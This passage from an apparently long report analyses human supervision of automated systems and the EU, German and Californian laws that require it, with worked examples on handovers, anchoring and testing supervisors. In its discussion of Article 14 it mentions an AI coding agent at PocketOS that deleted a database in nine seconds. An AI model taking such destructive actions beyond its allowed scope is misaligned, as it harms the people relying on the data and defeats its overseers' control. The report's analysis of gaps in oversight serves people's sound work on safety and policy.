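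Vogl and colleagues also compared two ways of moving a task from the aviators to the software. In some sessions the software took the task without asking, and in others it suggested the change and waited for the aviators to accept. The aviators understood the situation much better and trusted the software more when they had the choice. The best combination was a choice with no explanatory panel, and the worst was a forced change with one.

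The software in that experiment estimated workload from a model of every combination of tasks, and it could look five seconds ahead because the researchers had scripted what would happen. Without a script, a real system would have to infer workload from signs such as heart rate and eye movements, which are noisy and vary from person to person. If its estimate was wrong, it might hand a task back just when the operator was busiest.

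Every planned return of control also adds two handovers, one to the person and one back to the machine. Suppose an operator takes over once an hour in an eight-hour shift, 250 shifts a year. That makes 4,000 handovers, and if one in 1,000 goes wrong, these planned takeovers cause four mishaps a year. If the automation fails unexpectedly twice a year, and the practice raises the operator's chance of a successful takeover from 60 to 90 per cent, they also prevent 0.6 failed takeovers a year.

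The hourly schedule makes sense only if the mishaps it causes are much milder than the ones it prevents. At the same error rate, one manual shift a month would involve 24 handovers a year and cause about one mishap in 40 years. Operators might be less attentive from hour to hour than under the hourly schedule, but they would still practise running the process. They can also choose calm conditions for these shifts and have a colleague present, which they cannot do when the automation fails.

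### Delegating by named plans

Supervisors of many machines also lose track when they have to instruct each one separately. Christopher Miller and Raja Parasuraman proposed borrowing the playbook from American football, in which the quarterback calls a play by name and each player knows what to do. A supervisor might call "search" for eight drones, mark the area and set limits, such as a minimum battery charge of 30 per cent and no flights over the village. The software then divides the area and plans the routes, but the supervisor can specify some of the details, for example which drone goes first.

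If the supervisor needs 40 seconds to plan a route for one drone, eight routes take more than five minutes. A play that takes 60 seconds to call and check saves more than four minutes. The play also makes the drones easier to follow, because the supervisor knows their shared purpose and can look for any drone that does not fit it.

*A Flexible Delegation-Type Interface Enhances System Performance in Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Agents* (Parasuraman, Galster and colleagues, 2005) tested the idea with a simulated game of capture the flag. Participants directed up to eight robots against an opposing team. They could use plays, steer the robots from point to point by hand, or do both. Having both options worked best when the opponent's tactics varied, because participants could take over by hand when a play no longer suited the situation.

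A harder case is an event for which no play is suitable. *Evaluating the Benefits and Potential Costs of Automation Delegation for Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Shaw, Emfield and colleagues, 2010) describes an experiment in which people controlling three simulated drones unexpectedly faced such an event, which required manual control. People who had access to the most automated plays, and could also revert to manual control, responded fastest, unlike in the out-of-the-loop experiments, where people who had relied on automation responded slowly.

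This is encouraging, but the plays had been in use for only a short time, so manual skills had little chance to fade. Miller and Parasuraman, who devised the playbook, also took part in the study. An event that clearly requires manual control is easier to handle than a play that almost fits. For example, if the drones search the marked area correctly but the wind has carried a missing boat outside it, every drone will report success, and the supervisor has to notice that the plan is out of date.

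Someone has to write, test and revise the plays in a playbook, and supervisors have to learn what each one does. One mistaken call can also misdirect the whole fleet. Previewing all the routes before the drones set off would help supervisors catch such mistakes.

### Asking people to think first

Deliberate friction slows people down when they might otherwise accept a machine's answer without thinking. The usual method is to ask for their own judgement before showing them the machine's. Mitchell and colleagues recommend strategic points of friction for people who oversee AI agents, citing evidence that people are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own, an effect known as anchoring.

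Suppose a person answering 100 yes-or-no questions alone would get 80 right, the machine would get 90 right, and their errors are independent.

| | Machine right | Machine wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Person right** | 72 | 8 |
| **Person wrong** | 18 | 2 |

If the person accepts all 100 of the machine's answers, 10 will be wrong. If the person answers first, the two will disagree on 26 questions. If the person settles 90 per cent of these disagreements correctly, fewer than 5 of the 100 final answers will be wrong. But answering first helps only if the person can tell which answer is right on a second look, because the machine is right in 18 of the 26 disagreements and a person who always keeps the first answer will end up with 20 errors.

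Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three ways of delaying an AI system's advice to 199 people who were choosing how to make meals healthier. Some had to decide before they saw the advice, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. Taken together, these designs made people less likely to accept wrong advice than if they saw the advice and an explanation straight away. People gave the lowest ratings to the designs that most reduced acceptance of wrong advice. The designs gave more benefit to people who enjoy effortful thinking, though these people may need it least.

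Newer experiments suggest that the kind of friction matters. In some sessions of the 2025 study by Tatasciore and colleagues, the students had to ask for the fuller display. The researchers hoped this would make them read it more carefully, but their accuracy did not improve. Asking for information doesn't commit a person to an answer that might differ from the machine's. The aviators who had to accept each change of control did benefit from the interruption, but it gave them one more decision to make while they were busy.

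Interruptions can also become less effective with repetition, as Anthropic's test of permission requests suggested. A request that the testers could answer only by understanding the command might have worked better. For example, a developer might have to type the name of the database that a command will delete. At PocketOS, someone would have had to look up the identifier in the command. Such a check might take a minute, which would be tolerable a few times a day but not 200 times.

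### Who took part, and for how long

Licensed nuclear crews, ship navigators and Army aviators have tested transparent displays, but only in simulator sessions. The aviators' four sessions are also the best evidence from professionals on adaptive automation, since the studies of periodic manual control and named plans used short simulations. The friction experiment tested members of the public in a single online session. Only the ecological display was tested over months, with students as participants.

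Short tests can overstate or understate how well a display works in long-term use. People may read a new panel carefully during a two-hour session and ignore it by the third month. A display that seems cluttered on the first day may become easy to read with practice, so the aviators' extra workload might have faded. A plant could check for both effects by giving half its crews a new display for six months and testing every crew on the same simulated faults at the start, middle and end.

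## What the law requires of human supervisors

Legislators have begun to require human supervisors for automated systems, but their rules place the person in different positions.

| Rules | Where the supervisor stands | Date of application |
|---|---|---|
| Article 14 of the EU's AI Act | Any position, depending on the system | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Clause 3.2.4 of the EU's Machinery Regulation | On-call helper with a live view and a remote stop | January 2027 |
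| Germany's Road Traffic Act | On-call helper who approves manoeuvres | July 2021 |
| California's driverless vehicle regulations | On-call helper who advises the vehicle, or remote driver | April 2026 |

One test of a rule requiring human oversight is whether a firm could comply with it while its supervisor lacked the time, information or power to act.

### What an overseer must be able to do under Article 14

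The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, places most of its duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or protect a power supply. Article 14 requires that people can oversee these systems effectively while they are in use. The European Commission's *Article 14*, an online copy of the text as amended in July 2026, lists what the overseers must be able to do:

- understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies and malfunctions
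- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or halt the system in a safe state with a "stop" button or something similar

The company that puts the system on the market (the provider) must build in oversight measures, identify measures for the organisation using the system (the deployer) to carry out, or do both. Under Article 26, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. At a waterworks, the provider might supply the alarm and the override, while the deployer decides who is on duty overnight and what other work that person has to do.

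The list covers information and power, but not time. Suppose an alarm leaves the waterworks operator two minutes to prevent an overflow that takes five minutes to diagnose. The operator has the training, the display and the stop button, so the firm could satisfy every item on the list even though the timing condition fails. A court might still find that nobody could "effectively" oversee such a system. But the overseer needs these abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate", so the firm could argue that it had complied.

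The item on automation bias is also weak, because a firm could meet it with a slide in a training course. In the gauge experiments, people caught more failures after ten minutes of manual control, which changed their work and not only their awareness of the bias. The stop button helps only if the system can reach a safe state in time. A robotaxi halted in a traffic lane may block an ambulance, and the agent at PocketOS deleted the database in only nine seconds.

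Article 14 has one much stricter rule, for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other bodily features. With some exceptions for police and border control, nobody may act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it. No industrial system has to meet a similar requirement.

### Which industrial systems the AI Act covers, and when

Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses, including safety components in road traffic, critical digital infrastructure and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. Annex I adds AI in certain products that already need safety certification.

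In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the law's scope and timetable. It narrows the term "safety component". A component now has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, which excludes systems that only improve performance or automate work. However, a component still counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger people or property.

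| System, if used in the EU | Does Article 14 apply? |
|---|---|
| AI that shuts off a contaminated water supply | Yes |
| AI that controls data-centre cooling | Perhaps, if its failure would endanger people or property |
| AI that saves steam at a chemical plant | Probably not, because Annex III does not list chemical production |
| Driverless haul truck | Not directly; machinery law applies |
| Robotaxi | Not directly; vehicle law applies |
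| Coding agent | Usually not |

The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and a year later for the products in Annex I. They now start on 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, so as of December 2026 no company has to comply with Article 14 yet. The law firm Cooley explains that the dates moved because the technical standards that companies needed to demonstrate compliance were not ready.

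Some systems will be exempt for much longer. A provider that sold even one unit of a model before the deadline may keep selling that model without meeting the new duties, as long as the design does not change significantly. A power company could therefore install a controller in 2030 that was not designed to meet Article 14. Only systems intended for public authorities have a final compliance date, 2 August 2030. It is unclear how often an AI controller can learn from new data before its design has changed "significantly".

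Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue in *Regulating AI Agents* that the Act suits AI agents badly because it assumes that a system has clear boundaries and stable risks, and that each company involved has a distinct role. They add that agents are not necessarily high-risk under the Act. The PocketOS case supports both points. Three companies supplied the model, the coding tool and the database hosting, and a fourth used them. Software for car-rental firms is not among the high-risk uses listed in Annex III.

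They also claim, less convincingly, that the Act's approach to oversight is ill-suited to systems meant to work largely alone. Article 14 requires measures that match a system's autonomy, not approval of every action, so a firm could meet it partly by restricting what an agent can delete. The bigger problem is that the article does not cover most agents.

### Machines that move by themselves

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), covers driverless trucks in quarries and robots in warehouses. It applies from 20 January 2027, according to IBF Solutions, a machinery-safety company.

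Clause 3.2.4 of Annex III to the EU Machinery Regulation requires autonomous mobile machinery to have a supervisory function "where relevant". This function must give a remote supervisor "a complete and accurate view" of the machine's operation, movement and safe positioning. It must also alert the supervisor to dangerous or unforeseen situations, present or impending, that need intervention. The supervisor may use it only to stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position and state. The machine must not be able to run while the function is inactive.

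The short list of commands is sensible, because a remote supervisor with a poor view can do less damage by stopping a machine than by steering it. The supervisor is also not the main safeguard, because Clause 3.3 requires the machine's control system to perform its safety functions by itself, even while carrying out the supervisor's commands. Depending on the risks, the machine must work in an enclosed zone, detect people and obstacles, or both.

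One sentence in the clause could cause trouble because it requires the function to allow remote commands only when the supervisor can see the machine and its working area, directly or indirectly, and the protective devices are working. This is a good rule for starting a machine. If Australian mines had followed it, staff would have had to look at a truck before starting it remotely, although the rule might not have stopped the two trucks that drove off in 2019, because they resumed an old command by themselves. But the rule also covers stop commands, so read literally, it would disable the remote stop when the camera fails. Legislators almost certainly did not intend this.

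A manufacturer could comply with the clause even if the supervisor has too little time. The function must be active, but the clause does not require anyone to be looking at it. It also sets no response time and no limit on the number of machines per person. A mine controller whom Chirgwin found asleep could have had a complete and accurate view on the screen. The gap arises because the Regulation governs how manufacturers build machines, while employers decide how many people work each shift.

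The Digital Omnibus removed most of the AI Act's direct requirements for machinery. The European Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation by 2 August 2028. A memorandum published by the Northern Ireland Assembly lists human oversight among these requirements. EUROGIP, a French body that works on occupational risks, says their effect will depend on how the Commission words them. Until they are added, clause 3.2.4 will apply without the AI Act's provisions on understanding and overriding a system.

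### Germany's technical supervisor

Germany amended its Road Traffic Act in 2021 to allow driverless vehicles in areas approved by the authorities. Each vehicle needs a "technical supervisor", a natural person who can remotely switch off the automated driving and approve manoeuvres. The supervisor does not have to watch the vehicle continuously, and the Act does not limit how many vehicles one person may supervise.

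Suppose a lorry has broken down and a driverless shuttle could pass it only by crossing a solid line. The Act divides the work as follows:

1. The shuttle puts itself in a minimal risk condition, because it may not break a traffic rule on its own.
2. It proposes a manoeuvre and sends the supervisor the data needed to judge it.
3. The supervisor approves the manoeuvre only if the data are good enough and it would not endanger traffic.
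4. The shuttle carries it out.

The supervisor can also specify a manoeuvre, but the vehicle must not carry it out if doing so would endanger people. If the radio link fails, the vehicle must again seek a minimal risk condition by itself. A vehicle that needs help must signal this early enough for the supervisor to respond. If it signals the supervisor to deactivate the automated driving, the supervisor must do so without delay.

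The Act comes closer to passing the test than Article 14 does because it deals with time, information and power together. A supervisor who does not understand the picture can refuse, and the shuttle stays where it is. The Act does not specify how long it may stay there. If one supervisor had 50 shuttles and a storm brought down trees across the town, every shuttle could behave lawfully and a queue could still form, as it did in the San Francisco blackout.

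The implementing regulation of 2022 set demanding qualifications for supervisors: an engineering degree or comparable technical qualification, training on the vehicle, and a driving licence. An engineer may be better at interpreting a fault signal. But seeing whether a school bus has its lights on does not require a degree, and a rested person with a clear picture would probably do that better than a tired engineer.

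Injured people can claim against the vehicle's keeper, usually the operating company, without proving that anyone was at fault. The Act doubles the normal ceiling for such claims to €10 million for deaths and injuries in one accident. The keeper's compulsory insurance must also cover the technical supervisor, who can still be personally liable for negligence under general law.

### California's rules for remote staff

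California's regulations of April 2026 distinguish remote assistants from remote drivers. Under the California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, a remote assistant gives a vehicle information, advice or a revised goal, while a remote driver steers, brakes or accelerates it in real time. A companion text from the DMV extends the rules for remote staff to vehicles in commercial service.

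According to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), both assistants and drivers need training and a valid driving licence. They must be able to immobilise the vehicle, bring it to a controlled stop and follow instructions from emergency workers. The DMV has confirmed that the licence can be foreign, which settles for California a question Senator Markey's inquiry raised about staff abroad.

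Remote drivers of heavy vehicles may drive for at most 11 hours within a 14-hour shift. According to the Assembly's paper, other remote drivers have no such limit. Specialists who only advise trucks are not remote drivers, so the limit would apparently not cover them. Aurora's specialists do this work on 12-hour shifts.

Since July 2026 each company has had to run an emergency telephone line on which someone with situational awareness of the vehicle answers officials within 30 seconds. This is an improvement on the 53-minute call during the blackout, but the deadline covers only answering the telephone. A company could meet it and still leave a car blocking a fire engine for another half an hour.

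The regulations set no comparable deadline for answering requests from the cars. A company's safety case, the structured argument that its vehicles are acceptably safe, must describe the company's response times, the data its assistants receive, and the average and maximum transmission delays. The DMV can challenge a poor figure when it reviews the application, but the definition of a safety case does not specify how fast responses must be or how many staff must be on duty when requests surge.

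The new reporting duty will also miss much of the problem. Companies must report a "vehicle immobilization", including how long it lasted and whether it blocked an emergency vehicle. The term covers only stops in a traffic lane after which somebody has to retrieve or drive the car. In nearly all the long stops during the blackout, the car eventually drove on by itself, so companies would not have had to report those stops as immobilizations, even when the car had been waiting for an overloaded agent.

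Responsibility falls mainly on the company. Before testing vehicles, it must show that it can pay $5 million in damages. From July 2026, according to Inside Global Tech, police can send it a notice when one of its cars appears to break a traffic rule. These notices carry no set penalty, according to the Assembly's paper, so they are weaker than an ordinary traffic ticket. The DMV's new powers to reduce a company's fleet, hours or operating area give the company a stronger incentive to follow the rules. Previously, the DMV could only suspend or revoke a permit, and it rarely did.

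### Whether people can do what the rules ask

Ben Green, a researcher on technology and public policy, has objected to rules of this kind. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies and compared them with research on how people use algorithmic advice. He argued that people are generally unable to perform the oversight the policies prescribe, and that the policies therefore make it easier to adopt faulty algorithms, because everyone assumes that a person will catch the errors.

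Green wrote about governments, whose algorithms inform decisions on matters such as bail and benefits. The evidence from industry is more mixed. Anthropic's experiment on permission requests supports his criticism, as does the case of the safety driver in Tempe, who was supposed to make up for unfinished software. But HSE gives refineries some credit for an operator's response to an alarm, provided that the operator has time, an independent signal and nothing else to do. People can supervise under such conditions, so Green's criticism applies most strongly to laws that require a human supervisor without requiring these conditions.

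In *Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence*, Salgado-Criado (2025) asks why the overseer has to be human. He argues that a machine should do the checking if it is faster, more reliable and cheaper. Anthropic's classifier, for example, blocked far more dangerous commands than human testers did. Under Article 14, such a classifier could not replace human overseers entirely, but it could do the routine checking while people set its limits and review what it missed.

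Firms can test oversight before they rely on it, which is the best reply to Green. Green himself proposes requiring government agencies to show evidence that their form of human oversight works and then submit the plan to public review. A similar rule for industry could build on the word "effectively" in Article 14.

The test need not be large. Suppose a regulator wants supervisors to catch at least 90 per cent of a certain kind of fault. If their true rate were only 90 per cent, the chance of catching 29 independent faults in a row would be

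0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047.

A firm whose supervisors catch all 29 faults can therefore be about 95 per cent confident that their true detection rate is above 90 per cent. If they miss one, the firm needs 46 faults in total, with no other misses, to reach the same confidence.

The test conditions matter more than the arithmetic. The faults must occur without warning, on both day and night shifts, and some must occur while the supervisor is busy with something else. They should be spread over weeks, because people who see five faults in an hour will start looking for them. A firm that tests rested staff in a quiet room will get a good result, but a regulator will learn very little from it.

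### Who takes the blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Elish argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that the nearest human operator can absorb the blame for a failure despite having had little control over what happened. In her account, this protects the technology and the company behind it, as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. One of her cases is Air France 447, where early public discussion concentrated on the pilots' mistakes.

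The Tempe crash fits her description well. Prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber but charged the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. The driver was partly at fault, but the criminal case left out Uber's weak supervision of its drivers.

A legal duty to appoint a supervisor can make this worse, because it guarantees that there is someone to blame. Article 26 requires the supervisor to have authority, and after an accident a firm could cite that authority as proof that the supervisor should have stopped the machine. At Yokkaichi, operators who were able to switch off the AI telephoned first to ask whether they were allowed to. If such a call had delayed a necessary stop, the log would have shown only that the operator did not press the button.

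Salgado-Criado answers that responsibility can rest with firms, as it does for lifts. If a lift injures its passengers, the manufacturer or the maintenance company may be held responsible, even though nobody decided to make it fall. The comparison works for compensation, and German law provides a way to apply it to vehicles. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, also extends liability without fault to the makers of defective software.

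When an automated system has a human supervisor, the company can argue that the supervisor's mistake, and not its own design, caused an accident. It cannot make that argument about a lift, which has no operator. Even if an insurer pays compensation, the supervisor can still be dismissed or prosecuted. The Paris Court of Appeal did hold Air France and Airbus responsible for the crash of flight 447, but only 17 years after it happened.

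Legislators could reverse the burden of proof. After an accident, a firm could cite its supervisor's mistake as a defense only if it showed that the supervisor had enough time to act, a display that revealed the problem, and permission to stop the system without asking. In the Austin school bus incident, Waymo would have to produce the picture its agent saw, the time the agent took to answer, and the handling time it expected. Companies already log much of this, and a firm that had tested its supervisors beforehand would have its evidence ready.
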